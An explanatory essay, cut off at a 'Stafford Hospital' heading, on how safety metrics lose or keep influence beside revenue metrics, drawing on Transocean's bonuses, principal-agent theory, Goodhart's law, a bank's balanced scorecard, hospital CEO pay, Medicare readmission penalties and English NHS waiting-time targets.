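# What happens to safety metrics reported alongside revenue metrics inside organizations

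## How a safety metric enters a decision

A safety metric is a regularly reported figure for harm, quality or risk, such as injuries per hour worked on an oil rig or infections among a hospital's patients. A commercial metric is a regularly reported figure for revenue, profit, growth, usage or output. Many organizations report both on the same page or use both in the same bonus formula. The two conflict when the commercial metric looks good, the safety metric looks bad, and acting on the safety metric would cost money. This conflict has come up at a bank, in hospitals, in executive pay, at Boeing, in nuclear power, in software companies, and at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

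A metric is decision-relevant if a different value would have led to a different decision. Even an accurate and prominent metric may not be. For example, a factory manager might read the count of near-accidents every Monday but set the speed of the line from the order book, so the line would run just as fast if the count doubled. A metric can also shape decisions even though nobody mentions it for years, because everyone plans around keeping it within bounds. Outsiders therefore learn most about a safety metric's influence from the occasions when it turned bad while money was at stake.

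### Four ways to tie a metric to a decision

An organization can simply report a safety metric. It can give the metric a weight, meaning the share of a combined score or bonus that depends on it. It can make the metric a gate, a condition that an activity must meet before it may start, continue or expand. Or it can assign the metric to a person or committee that can veto the activity. Under any of these arrangements, someone may still decide to go ahead despite an unfavorable safety metric or an unmet gate. Such a decision is called an override.

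Reporting alone can change behaviour if the right people read the report. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes a study of American mines after a 2010 law required publicly traded mine owners to include injuries and safety citations in their financial reports. Citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, compared with mines whose owners the law did not cover, even though the records were already public on the mine regulator's website. Productivity fell by 0.9%. Investors seem to have supplied the pressure. Mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company disclosed an imminent-danger order in a stock-market filing as when the order appeared only on the website. Investors can't react this way to a dashboard that only the company's own managers see.

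Weights and gates both attach consequences to the metric, and some invented figures show how differently they do it. Take an executive whose bonus depends 80% on a financial score and 20% on a safety score, where 100% means on target. The financial score comes in at 150% and the safety score at zero:

0.8 × 150% + 0.2 × 0% = 120% of the target bonus

The executive earns 20% more than the target bonus in a year when the safety score was zero. Had safety been on target, the bonus would have been 140% of target, so the safety failure reduced it by 20 percentage points. An extra 25 points of financial score would make up for that loss. If the company instead paid a bonus only when the safety score reached 50%, the executive would get nothing that year, however high the financial score.

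Transocean, the drilling contractor that owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, used both versions within three years, according to its letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Transocean, 2011). In 2008, after fatal accidents, the board's pay committee gave the safety part of the bonus a score of zero, but the top executives still received 87.4% of their target bonus on average. In 2009, after deaths in four operating regions within a short time, the committee cancelled the entire bonus. In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people. Safety counted for 25% of the bonus that year. The formula used injury statistics for the whole fleet and produced a safety score of 115%. The committee set one of the two safety components to zero, which lowered the score to 67.4%.

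That override favoured safety, but it cost the executives only about 12 points of their target bonus. They received 44.8% of target, mainly because the cash-flow measure, which carried half the total weight, paid nothing. Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011) put the bonuses of five top executives at $898,282. The committee's 2009 decision amounted to a gate, but the committee improvised it after the deaths and did not apply it again the next year, when more people died.

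Gates have drawbacks too. In the invented example, a safety score of 51% earns the same bonus as a score of 100%, so the gate gives the executive no reason to improve beyond the threshold. A one-point difference in measurement can also decide the entire bonus. And a gate that closes only after a disaster may do little in ordinary years. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's *Prudential practice guide CPG 511 Remuneration* (2026), written for banks, insurers and pension funds, advises that pay should respond routinely to non-financial measures, because measures that rarely move pay have little scope to influence behaviour.

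### Why rewards for output can crowd out safety work

The bonus calculation shows what people receive but not how they respond. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) set out the standard model of that response. In one of its examples, a factory pays workers by the piece. If volume is easy to count and quality isn't, workers may produce more goods of lower quality. Pay affects how people divide their attention among tasks as well as encouraging effort overall.

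A simple version of the model has a worker who divides effort between output, t₁, and safety, t₂. The employer pays a₁ for each unit of output effort and a₂ for each unit of safety effort. These rewards can stand for promotion or praise as well as money. The effort costs the worker

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁·t₂

The squared terms mean that each further unit of a task is more tiring than the last. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If k is above zero they compete: time spent on output makes safety work more costly to fit in. The worker chooses the efforts that maximize a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C, which means pushing each task to the point where one more unit costs as much as it pays. This gives two equations, a₁ = t₁ + k·t₂ and a₂ = t₂ + k·t₁, and solving them for safety effort gives

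t₂ = (a₂ − k·a₁) / (1 − k²), or zero if that is negative.

Whenever the tasks compete, the reward for output, a₁, has a minus sign in the formula for safety effort. The numbers below are again invented for illustration.

| Reward for output (a₁) | Reward for safety (a₂) | Safety effort if the tasks compete (k = 0.5) | Safety effort if they help each other (k = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
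| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 |

The reward for safety is the same in the first and second rows. The employer only pays more for output in the second, and with k at 0.5 safety effort falls to zero. An employer who looked at the safety incentive by itself would find nothing wrong with it. If the two rewards have to add up to 1, as weights do, then at k = 0.5 any safety weight up to one third produces no safety effort.

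If k is negative, a larger reward for output raises safety effort instead. Maintenance that prevents breakdowns is a plausible example. Much of the disagreement over whether safety "pays for itself" is about the sign of k, which may depend on the period the output measure covers. Stopping a production line to fix a fault lowers output that week but may raise it over the year.

Real workers do some safety work even where the table shows zero, out of conscience, professional habit or fear of getting hurt, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will put in some effort unpaid. The model is therefore better evidence for the direction of the pressure than for its size.

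Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an employer can't measure safety at all, the best reward for output depends on B₁ − B₂·(C₁₂/C₂₂). Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more output and a little more safety, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much safety effort each extra unit of output effort displaces. The more valuable safety is, the less the employer should reward output. If safety is indispensable and the worker can shift effort freely, the best contract is a flat wage.

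Few companies will stop rewarding output, but the same analysis offers two other remedies. One is to restrict what people may do, which Holmstrom and Milgrom treat as a substitute for incentives where performance is hard to assess, and this is the economic case for a gate. The other is to split the job, so that one person does the easily measured work under strong incentives and another does the rest for steadier pay.

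Splitting the job suggests having a separate safety officer, but the officer needs authority as well as a separate salary. If the officer can only advise, the production manager still decides how fast the line runs. Another branch of contract theory deals with that authority. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on that year's economics award explains that a contract that can't specify what to do in every future situation has to specify who decides. A veto gives the safety officer that decision when no gate covers a risk.

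There is a theoretical case for weighting the measures in a pay formula. Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who devised the balanced scorecard, a management report that sets non-financial metrics beside financial ones, worried that a weighted formula could pay a manager well for meeting only a few objectives. They suggested paying only if a whole set of critical measures reached minimum levels. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) found no theoretical justification for this worry under certain conditions. A weighted formula draws out the best possible effort if the company chooses the weights optimally, a court could verify every measure, and the scorecard is balanced in the strict sense that no action can move one measure without also moving another measure or the company's real objective. Safety metrics seem unlikely to meet the verification condition, because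 accounting standards cover financial figures but there are mostly no equivalents for staff surveys and judgments about near-accidents.

### How a metric loses its force

A safety metric can remain in the bonus plan or the approval process but stop affecting decisions. This can happen in at least six ways.

1. Someone cuts its weight, possibly before the rule takes effect. APRA first proposed that financial measures should determine no more than half of variable pay. After strong opposition from the industry, as the trade publication Banking Day reported, the regulator settled for requiring "material weight" on non-financial measures. APRA's guide does ask boards to check that financial out-performance can't overshadow that weight, a test that the 80/20 formula above would fail.

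2. Someone makes the target easy. Transocean's 2010 target for its injury rate was a 5% improvement on the year before, which sounds demanding. Under the payment scale, however, a rate 10% worse than target, and so worse than the previous year's, would still have earned three quarters of that component.

3. It measures the wrong thing. Transocean's injury rate counted a death as one case, the same as an injury that kept somebody from part of their normal duties. Its other index gave more points to graver incidents, but only once an incident had occurred. Neither could register a growing chance of a blowout. This is how the company came to describe 2010 as "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history."

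4. Managers explain its bad values away. The accident was a freak, or the contractor's fault, or the team meant well. APRA tells boards not to excuse poor outcomes on the basis of good intent, and not to wait until a problem becomes public before acting.

5. Its owners lose staff or rank. The figure goes on appearing every month while fewer people check it and nobody senior argues for it. APRA wants boards to watch whether pay is good enough to keep qualified risk staff. It also wants the managers whom those staff oversee to have no say in their bonuses.

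6. People game it.

The last of these is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once an authority uses them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, only one of which requires anyone to act in bad faith.

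In the regressional form, the metric equals the true goal plus random noise. A company that promotes the managers of the plants with the fewest accidents will promote some who are careful and some who were lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric. The extremal form arises when pressure pushes the metric beyond the range in which people observed it to work. Plants with more inspections may have fewer accidents, up to the point where inspections leave no time for repairs. In the causal form, an intervention changes the metric without changing what it is meant to measure, as when an office clears its backlog of safety complaints by closing them without fixing the hazards.

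In the adversarial form, people can manipulate a metric to serve their own goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve the teacher's own performance rating. People at the drilling company Transocean had similar opportunities. Its injury rate excluded injuries that needed only minor first aid, so the classification of a wound could affect a bonus. The managers responsible for the rig also filled in the report that determined each incident's score on the severity index, subject to company review.

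Manheim and Garrabrant add that the damage grows with the effort people put into optimizing the metric. When a company moves a safety metric from a report into a bonus, or from a bonus into a gate, its staff have more reason to improve safety, but also more reason to improve the number without making anything safer.

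## A bank's balanced scorecard

Kaplan and Norton introduced the balanced scorecard in a 1992 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. The scorecard sorts a company's metrics into four perspectives: financial results, customer relations, internal business processes, and learning and growth. A clothing retailer might track return on sales as a financial metric, repeat purchases as a customer metric, faulty goods as a process metric, and staff training as a learning metric. Safety metrics would usually belong with internal processes.

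The scorecard was a response to the complaint that accounting figures describe only what a company has already done. A business can raise this year's profit by neglecting its customers or equipment, and the accounts may not show the damage for years. Kaplan and Norton compared their scorecard to the dials in an aircraft cockpit.

Tracking several metrics is useful only if they measure different things. If customer satisfaction always rose and fell with profit, a company wouldn't need to measure it separately. Business metrics mostly do measure different things. The management scholar Marshall Meyer points out in *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002) that profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and operating efficiency correlate weakly across firms, and sometimes negatively.

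A balanced scorecard is awkward to use for setting bonuses. A manager can do well on some metrics and badly on others, but a bonus is a single sum, so someone has to decide how far good profits make up for a bad result elsewhere. Kaplan himself said companies should hesitate to link the scorecard to pay. He wanted them to try the metrics first for several months, perhaps a year, and check that the data were solid. Meyer thinks this understates the problem, because in a competitive market the right metrics can suddenly become the wrong ones.

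A safety metric has an uncertain place in a balanced scorecard. Non-financial metrics are usually justified as predictors of financial results, and *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard* (Kaplan, 2010) kept financial metrics as the ultimate outcome. By that reasoning, a company could drop a safety metric that doesn't help predict profit. Meyer makes an exception for metrics that firms track for regulatory, ethical or security reasons.

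The balanced scorecard spread widely anyway. *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams* (Griffith and Neely, 2008) cites surveys in which 26% of firms in Germany, Switzerland and Austria and 44% of firms in North America used one.

### Three bonus plans at one bank

In *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (2003), Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer studied what happened when an international retail bank, which they call Global Financial Services, tied pay to a scorecard.

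The bank first paid its branch managers based on profit. When its results worsened in the 1990s, it adopted a formula that weighted many financial and non-financial metrics. The formula grew complicated, and managers learned to earn bonuses from it without producing financial results. Meyer dates the formula to 1993–1995 and the scorecard to 1996. Under the scorecard, each branch manager's superior decided how much weight to give each metric.

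*A Review of Empirical Studies on Non-Financial Measurements* (Aihara and Kondo, 2005) describes the version of the scorecard used in the bank's western region. It had six categories: financial results, strategy, customers, control, people and standards. The first three used quantitative data, and superiors rated the other three by judgment. Control was probably the closest to a safety metric, since a bank's controls are its checks against error, fraud and rule-breaking. A superior's opinion determined both the control rating and how much that rating mattered.

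Ittner, Larcker and Meyer couldn't directly observe how superiors weighted the metrics. They inferred the weights from a sample of 75 by testing statistically how well the scorecard results explained branch managers' bonuses, and they interviewed people at the bank to help interpret the numbers. Financial metrics received more weight than non-financial ones, according to a summary of the paper by the accounting professor James R. Martin. Customer metrics also received more weight than the categories that superiors rated by judgment. According to Aihara and Kondo, the quantitative metrics accounted for only about half of the bonuses, and the rest depended on the superior's discretion.

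Superiors didn't favour the non-financial metrics that best predicted financial results, either, which is hard to reconcile with the business case for a scorecard. Such metrics can be informative. In an earlier study that Aihara and Kondo review, Ittner and Larcker found that customer satisfaction predicted the next period's revenue across 73 branches of a bank in the western United States that was adopting a scorecard.

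Martin writes that the superiors at Global Financial Services also brought in factors that weren't on the scorecard, ignored some that were, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. A branch manager who spent the spring repairing weak controls couldn't be sure that control would count in the summer. A superior could also override a bad control rating by giving it little weight, without having to record that decision.

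Branch managers complained of favouritism and of not knowing what earned a bonus. In a survey, 32% were satisfied with the plan and 45% were dissatisfied. The bank dropped the plan, but accounts of its replacement differ. Aihara and Kondo describe a formula that kept the scorecard's basic idea and left as little as possible to judgment. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer, who are the better authority on their own case, report a formula based solely on revenue. If they are right, control and customer satisfaction, whose weight in the bonus had been unpredictable, no longer counted towards it.

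The study is good evidence of what superiors rewarded, but it can't establish why. A superior who gave control little weight may have cared only about revenue, or may have distrusted the ratings. The statistical method could also understate how much control mattered. If nearly every branch received the same control rating, that rating couldn't explain differences in bonuses, even if a bad one would have cost a manager the whole bonus. This is plausible because Meyer observes that metrics, especially non-financial ones, lose variation as companies use them. The data also come from one region of one bank, with no comparison group under a different plan.

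### Experiments on neglected metrics

Experiments can separate some of these explanations because the researcher controls what the evaluator sees. In *The balanced scorecard*, Lipe and Salterio (2000) compared common metrics, which appear on several units' scorecards, with unique metrics, which appear on only one.

Lipe and Salterio's participants were 58 MBA students, according to a summary by Taylor (2004). Each student rated the managers of two divisions of a clothing company, using a description of each division's strategy and a scorecard with targets and results. Lipe and Salterio varied the results on the common and unique metrics independently, which gave four versions of the exercise. Good results on the common metrics raised a manager's rating, but good results on the unique metrics did not, even though the unique metrics were supposed to capture what was special about each division's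 strategy.

Evaluators probably favor common metrics because they are easier to compare. An evaluator can compare two divisions' profit margins directly, but a refinery's count of faulty pressure valves has no counterpart in the marketing department. Taylor points out that financial metrics are often common to all divisions, while non-financial ones are often unique to one. Evaluators who prefer common metrics can therefore end up favoring financial ones without intending to. The same bias would favor an injury rate that every division reported in the same way.

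Later experiments mostly found the bias again. Banker, Chang and Pizzini (2004), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, found it too, but reversed it by giving evaluators detailed information about how metrics were linked to a unit's strategy. Those evaluators relied more on the linked metrics than on the common ones. Kang and Fredin (2012), in *The balanced scorecard*, describe their study as one of many to document the bias. They reduced it by giving evaluators feedback about the importance of using every metric.

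Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), however, found in *Using the Balanced Scorecard* that evaluators used both common and unique metrics. They note that performance differed by only about 4% in Lipe and Salterio's experiment. Evaluators who ignore a small difference on an unfamiliar metric might still react to a large one, which would matter a good deal for safety because the worrying values are often extreme.

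The common-metrics bias doesn't explain what happened at the bank very well, since the branches shared the same six categories. An experiment in *Differential Weighting of Objective Versus Subjective Measures in Performance Evaluation* (Dai, Kuang and Tang, 2018) comes closer. Professional employees played the part of a human resources director and rated the managers of two distribution centres. One manager did better on two metrics taken from company records, and the other did better on two that a vice president had rated by judgment. The researchers told participants that the vice president's ratings had proved about as accurate and reliable as the records, but participants still gave the higher rating to the manager who did better on the recorded metrics.

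In a second experiment, one manager did better on innovation and the other on the use of warehouse capacity. The two received similar ratings when the innovation figure came from company records, but the more innovative manager received a lower rating when the figure came from someone's judgment. Participants seem to have felt that relying on recorded data made their decision more scientific. They didn't think judgment was inappropriate or that the judged metrics mattered less.

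That would help explain why superiors at the bank gave little weight to control, people and standards. It can't be the whole explanation, because the strategy results were quantitative too and superiors didn't favour them.

### Making evaluators justify their ratings

Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004), in *The balanced scorecard*, tried two remedies for the common-metrics bias. They required some evaluators to justify their ratings to a superior, expecting this to make them work harder. They gave some a third-party report vouching for the quality of the scorecard's metrics. Either remedy increased the use of unique metrics.

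Both remedies are easy enough for a real company to copy. Requiring a justification for each rating would also have exposed the unrecorded overrides that the bank's plan allowed. But the effect may depend on who hears the justification. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, found that accountable managers don't always emphasize the most accurate information and may instead emphasize whatever is acceptable to the people they answer to. A regional director who has to defend bonuses to a head of sales might learn to defend them with sales figures. Dai and colleagues also cite an experiment in which holding superiors accountable for the results of their evaluations made them worse at using the relevant information.

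Assurance avoids that difficulty because an auditor's report doesn't depend on the superior's audience. But it addresses only neglect caused by doubt about the safety figures. A superior who believes the figures but cares more about revenue can still pay the same bonus.

### The case for discretion

Some metrics deserve little weight. Ittner and Larcker studied more than sixty companies and surveyed 297 senior executives for a 2003 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. Martin reports that they found 70% of companies used metrics that lacked statistical validity or reliability. One home finance company had a dashboard of nearly 300 metrics. A superior who gave full weight to every figure on such a dashboard would be basing rewards largely on noise.

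Field studies suggest that superiors often use discretion for this purpose. Woods (2008), in *Subjective Adjustments to Objective Performance Measures*, examined 434 metrics for 111 audit managers in a large internal audit organization that let supervisors adjust scores up or down. Supervisors adjusted metrics that they saw as incomplete, unverifiable or noisy, though Woods found costs as well as benefits. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004), in *Determinants and Effects of Subjectivity in Incentives*, studied 526 department managers in 250 car dealerships. Dealerships used discretionary bonuses to make up for weaknesses in their quantitative metrics and to protect managers from some of the risk in their pay. They were also more likely to use them where managers could manipulate the numbers easily, according to Chicago Booth's *Forget about CEOs, how Should We Pay Employees?*

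Discretion can also work in favour of safety, as it did when Transocean's pay committee lowered the safety score after the Deepwater Horizon deaths.

Still, this defence covers only part of what happened at the bank. A superior who distrusts a noisy metric should discount it fairly steadily, but the bank's superiors kept changing their criteria. Dai and colleagues' participants discounted metrics based on judgment even after learning that the metrics were reliable. Research reviewed by Dai and colleagues shows that discretion also tends to make ratings more lenient and more alike, so a superior who has to judge a branch's controls may rarely call them bad. A company that distrusts its safety metric can improve the data or announce a lower weight in advance. Either would let its employees, and anyone checking on them, see how much safety counts.

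A fixed formula removes the superior's discretion, but it creates other problems. Griffith and Neely studied a distributor of heating and plumbing products that introduced a scorecard bonus in one division in August 2002 and kept a profit-based bonus in another. The scorecard had 17 metrics. Each month a branch earned 3 points per employee for every metric graded green, 1.5 for amber and nothing for red. A point was worth £1 to ordinary staff, so they could earn at most £51 a month, about 5% of salary.

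No manager could quietly shift the weight towards profit under this plan, but all 17 metrics counted equally. A branch with one red grade and sixteen greens would still earn 48 of the 51 points, or 94% of the maximum bonus, even if the red grade was for something dangerous. The scheme changed behaviour. Sales rose, but so did costs, and trading profits didn't increase overall. Branches with more experienced managers responded better, perhaps because those managers could tell which metrics deserved more effort.

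Broader surveys give little reason to think that adopting a scorecard determines how much weight each metric gets. *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms* (Ittner, Larcker and Randall, 2003) found that firms using scorecards were more satisfied with their measurement systems, but their economic performance hardly differed from that of other firms. According to Aihara and Kondo's account of the same survey, firms with scorecards also relied on non-financial metrics about as much as firms without them. There is less evidence on pay. Of the 117 empirical studies of the balanced scorecard that Albertsen and Lueg (2014) reviewed, 30 considered pay, and only six reported a scorecard with every perspective linked to pay.

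## Quality metrics in hospitals

American hospitals publish figures for deaths, readmissions and adherence to recommended treatment, unlike the retail bank, where a branch's control rating was one superior's opinion and outsiders could not see it. Nonprofit hospitals must also disclose their chief executives' pay in tax filings, so researchers can check whether boards pay more for better care.

### What American hospital boards reward

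Karen Joynt of the Harvard School of Public Health and three colleagues studied 1,877 chief executives, who ran 2,681 private nonprofit hospitals. They compared each hospital's results in 2008 with its chief executive's pay in 2009. Median pay was $404,938, according to McCarthy's *CEO pay at US non-profit hospitals not associated with quality or charity*. The median was $117,933 in the lowest-paid tenth and $1,662,548 in the highest-paid tenth.

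Larger hospitals paid their chief executives more, by about $550 per extra bed, and teaching hospitals paid $425,078 more than others. After adjusting for such differences, Joynt and colleagues found that hospitals with a lot of advanced technology paid $135,862 more than those with little. Their technology index covered scanners and complex operations such as transplants, according to KFF Health News' *Pay For Hospital CEOs Linked More To Technology, Patient Satisfaction Than Quality*. Hospitals with high patient satisfaction paid $51,706 more than those with low satisfaction. The researchers detected no link between pay and death rates, readmission rates or how consistently a hospital followed recommended care.

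Pay had no detectable link with hospitals' margins either, so these results don't show boards choosing profit over patients. Boards also paid more where patient satisfaction was high, which is a quality metric of a kind. Joynt and colleagues suggested that boards may find satisfaction easier to assess than risk-adjusted mortality. But it may not reflect the quality of medical care very well. Warren Browner, who ran the California Pacific Medical Center, wrote that its patients in private rooms gave higher marks to the doctors, the tests and even the food.

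Browner mainly objected that boards may reward quality metrics the researchers couldn't see. Every hospital chief executive Browner knew with incentive pay already had quality goals, as did about three-quarters of those in a recent survey. Ashish Jha, one of Joynt's co-authors, accepted that boards might use internal metrics but thought it hard to argue that death rates after a heart attack don't matter.

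Browner's objection has some merit, because a quality bonus could be real and still too small for this kind of study to detect. Suppose a chief executive earns $600,000, a fifth of it as a bonus, and a quarter of the bonus depends on quality. Quality is then worth at most $30,000 a year. The estimate for patient satisfaction had a margin of error of about $37,000 either way, so the study could easily have missed an effect of $30,000. Outsiders can't check the bonus terms because hospitals' public descriptions of them are vague and lack specific targets, according to *What do nonprofit hospitals reward*. That study used more recent data and again found that higher patient satisfaction was associated with higher pay.

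Derek Jenkins, Marah Short and Vivian Ho of Rice University compared chief executives' pay with hospital quality at 1,047 nonprofit health systems and independent hospitals in 2012 and 812 in 2019. Their study, published in *Medical Care* in 2025, measured quality by the share of pneumonia patients who died within 30 days and the share of all patients who returned to hospital within 30 days. In 2012, chief executives of hospitals with better results earned roughly 11% to 12% more, according to ACDIS's *Hospital size plays pivotal role in determining CEO compensation, study indicates*. By 2019 the difference was under 10%.

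That is a small decline, and the differences by hospital size are more striking. Running an organization with 500 or more beds, rather than fewer than 100, was associated with 134% more pay in 2012 and 157% more in 2019. Average pay meanwhile rose 34% after inflation, to about $1.3 million. Rice University's *Nonprofit hospital CEOs rewarded more for size, profits than quality of care* reports that Jenkins worried boards were encouraging executives to expand rather than to improve care. The data compare executives at different hospitals, so they can't quite show that. A large hospital may pay more because it is harder to run or competes for different candidates. But a chief executive who looked at what others earned would see that pay was more closely related to bed counts than to death rates.

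The weak reward for quality may also reflect a weak reward for performance in general. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) found that at nonprofit hospitals, chief executives' pay and job security depended less on performance than they did at for-profit hospitals.

Many hospital boards have spent little time on quality. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a review of earlier research, describes a survey of 30 organizations in which quality was on the agenda at only about a third of board meetings. Most boards in the reviewed studies spent a quarter of their time or less on quality, though few said that financial goals mattered more than quality.

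Boards that spent more than 20% or 25% of their time on quality tended to run better-performing hospitals. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality* reports a similar pattern for boards that reviewed quality through dashboards or balanced scorecards, although the associations were generally small. Good results may make boards more willing to discuss quality, so neither pattern proves that board attention to quality improves care.

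### Medicare's readmission penalties

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, gave hospitals a financial reason to watch one quality metric, the readmission rate. Nearly a fifth of its patients return to hospital after discharge, at an estimated cost of $26 billion a year, according to *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint*. Some return because the first stay went badly or nobody arranged their care at home. A hospital that prevented such returns used to lose income, because Medicare paid for each new admission.

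Since October 2012, Medicare has cut its payments to hospitals with too many readmissions within 30 days. It started with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and later added operations such as hip and knee replacements. In the original version, Medicare calculated an excess readmission ratio for each condition:

excess readmission ratio = the hospital's readmissions ÷ the readmissions expected at an average hospital with similar patients

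Medicare penalized hospitals whose ratio of actual to expected readmissions was above 1. In a hypothetical example with simplified statistics, a hospital treats 200 heart-failure patients at $10,000 each, and 48 of them return within 30 days. An average hospital with the same patients would have had 40 returns, so the ratio is 48 ÷ 40 = 1.2. Medicare counts 20% of the $2 million it paid for those patients, or $400,000, as payment for excess readmissions. If Medicare pays the hospital $50 million a year for all admissions, the penalty is 0.8% of that.

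The hospital earned about $80,000 from the eight extra readmissions, so it now gains much more by preventing them than it loses in income. The law caps the total penalty at 3% of Medicare's payments, which would be $1.5 million for this hospital.

Medicare's readmission penalties reach hospitals slowly. Medicare set penalties for the 2017 fiscal year using discharges from July 2012 to June 2015, according to *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program on the Duration*. Because Medicare compared hospitals with one another, about half would always face a penalty, however much they all improved. The actual share can be higher, since a hospital can be penalized for a single bad readmission ratio. In 2014–2015, Medicare penalized two-thirds of American hospitals a total of $428 million.

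Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016 that the readmission rate for the targeted conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015. The rate for other conditions also fell, from 15.3% to 13.1%.

The penalties may not fully explain the improvement. If money drove it, hospitals that depend heavily on Medicare should have improved most. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found no difference in improvement between hospitals with large and small shares of Medicare patients. An earlier study of 144 New York hospitals had found the same. Perhaps hospital managers disliked appearing on a list of poor performers, regardless of the size of the penalty. Medicare had also begun publishing readmission rates before it introduced the penalties.

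Some of the improvement came from changes in how hospitals recorded diagnoses. The expected number of readmissions depends on how ill the patients are, which Medicare judges from the diagnoses the hospital records. If the hospital in the example recorded more of its patients' other illnesses, the expected number might rise from 40 to 48. The ratio would fall to 1 and the hospital would avoid the penalty, although 48 patients would still have been readmitted. The added diagnoses could all be accurate, since the earlier records may have been incomplete.

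Just as the programme was starting, a new electronic format let hospitals list more diagnoses on each claim. Christopher Ody and colleagues estimated in *Health Affairs* in 2019 that this change accounted for 48% of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions for the targeted conditions. When they also corrected for differences in starting rates, the fall looked no different from that in two comparison groups. They concluded that the penalties either had no effect or reduced readmissions across the whole system.

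A more serious worry was that hospitals might turn away people who needed to be admitted. A patient who dies at home can't be readmitted, so the readmission rate could improve while care got worse. The first national figures were fairly reassuring. *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization* found that death rates for heart attacks and pneumonia fell or held steady while readmissions declined, but the death rate for heart failure rose by 0.2 percentage points.

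Later researchers disagreed about how to interpret the deaths. Gupta and colleagues found that mortality increased after the programme began. Khera and colleagues, in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, examined all patients in traditional Medicare with the three original conditions. Deaths in the month after discharge began rising in 2007 for heart failure and in 2006 for pneumonia, more than three years before the government announced the programme. The increases did not speed up after the announcement or after the penalties started. Deaths inside hospitals fell for all three conditions.

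An invited commentary on that study was less positive. As corrected in *Error in Text* (2018), it noted that progress in reducing in-hospital deaths slowed for two of the three conditions after the announcement, then resumed its earlier pace once the penalties took effect. It also pointed out that deaths in hospital affect the figures for deaths after discharge. A hospital that keeps more very sick patients alive will discharge more people who are likely to die soon, so a rise in deaths after discharge needn't mean worse care.

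The timing is good evidence that the penalties didn't cause the long rise in deaths after discharge, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Counting deaths and readmissions together would prevent a hospital's score from improving when a patient dies instead of returning.

Medicare still penalizes hospitals for excess readmissions, but since fiscal 2019 it has compared each hospital with others that treat a similar share of poor patients. It made this change because hospitals with many poor patients had been much more likely to be penalized. A rule finalized in 2025 bases penalties from fiscal 2027 on two years of data instead of three and includes patients covered by Medicare Advantage, the version of the programme that private insurers run.

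### English waiting-time targets

From 2001, England's Department of Health combined about 50 measures into an annual star rating for each National Health Service (NHS) organization. A few key targets, several of them for waiting times, mattered most. The department published the ratings, gave the best performers more freedom, and put managers of the worst at greater risk of dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, called the system "targets and terror".

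Ambulance services' reported response times improved greatly when sanctions were added to an existing target. Since 1996, the services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. The target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst service reported nearly 70%.

Hospitals reported large improvements too. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Long waits for planned treatment almost disappeared. In March 2003, the share of patients on the waiting list who had waited more than a year was close to zero in England, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, which had similar health services without star ratings.

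Some of the English improvement existed only in the records. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. These services' records showed a suspicious spike of calls at eight minutes and very few just after. In 2004–05, hospitals reported seeing 96% of accident and emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients said they were seen that quickly. The patients' figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so at least part of the improvement seems to have been real.

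Other hospitals met the targets by moving the delay elsewhere. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of their entering the building, which left fewer ambulances free for new emergencies. Some cancelled operations and drafted in extra staff for the period when performance counted toward the targets. Others put trolleys in hallways and classified them as beds.

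In the worst case, managers of an eye clinic at a major hospital met the target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort when an employer rewards only one of two competing tasks.

Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. When the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked 41 hospital trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood suspected that the government preferred not to scrutinize numbers that made it look successful. They recommended independent audits, less predictable checks and more in-person inspections, which had uncovered much of the known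 gaming.

Their evidence still favours the view that the sanctions worked. Gaming would have to be very widespread to explain the whole gap between England and the rest of the United Kingdom, and the studies they cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of organizations. Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes, had "no doubt" that the approach cut waiting times in England.

Penalizing hospitals for long waits did not improve the metrics left out of the key targets. A hospital could hold three stars, the top rating, while one of its clinical services was dangerously bad. One study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

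### Stafford Hospital
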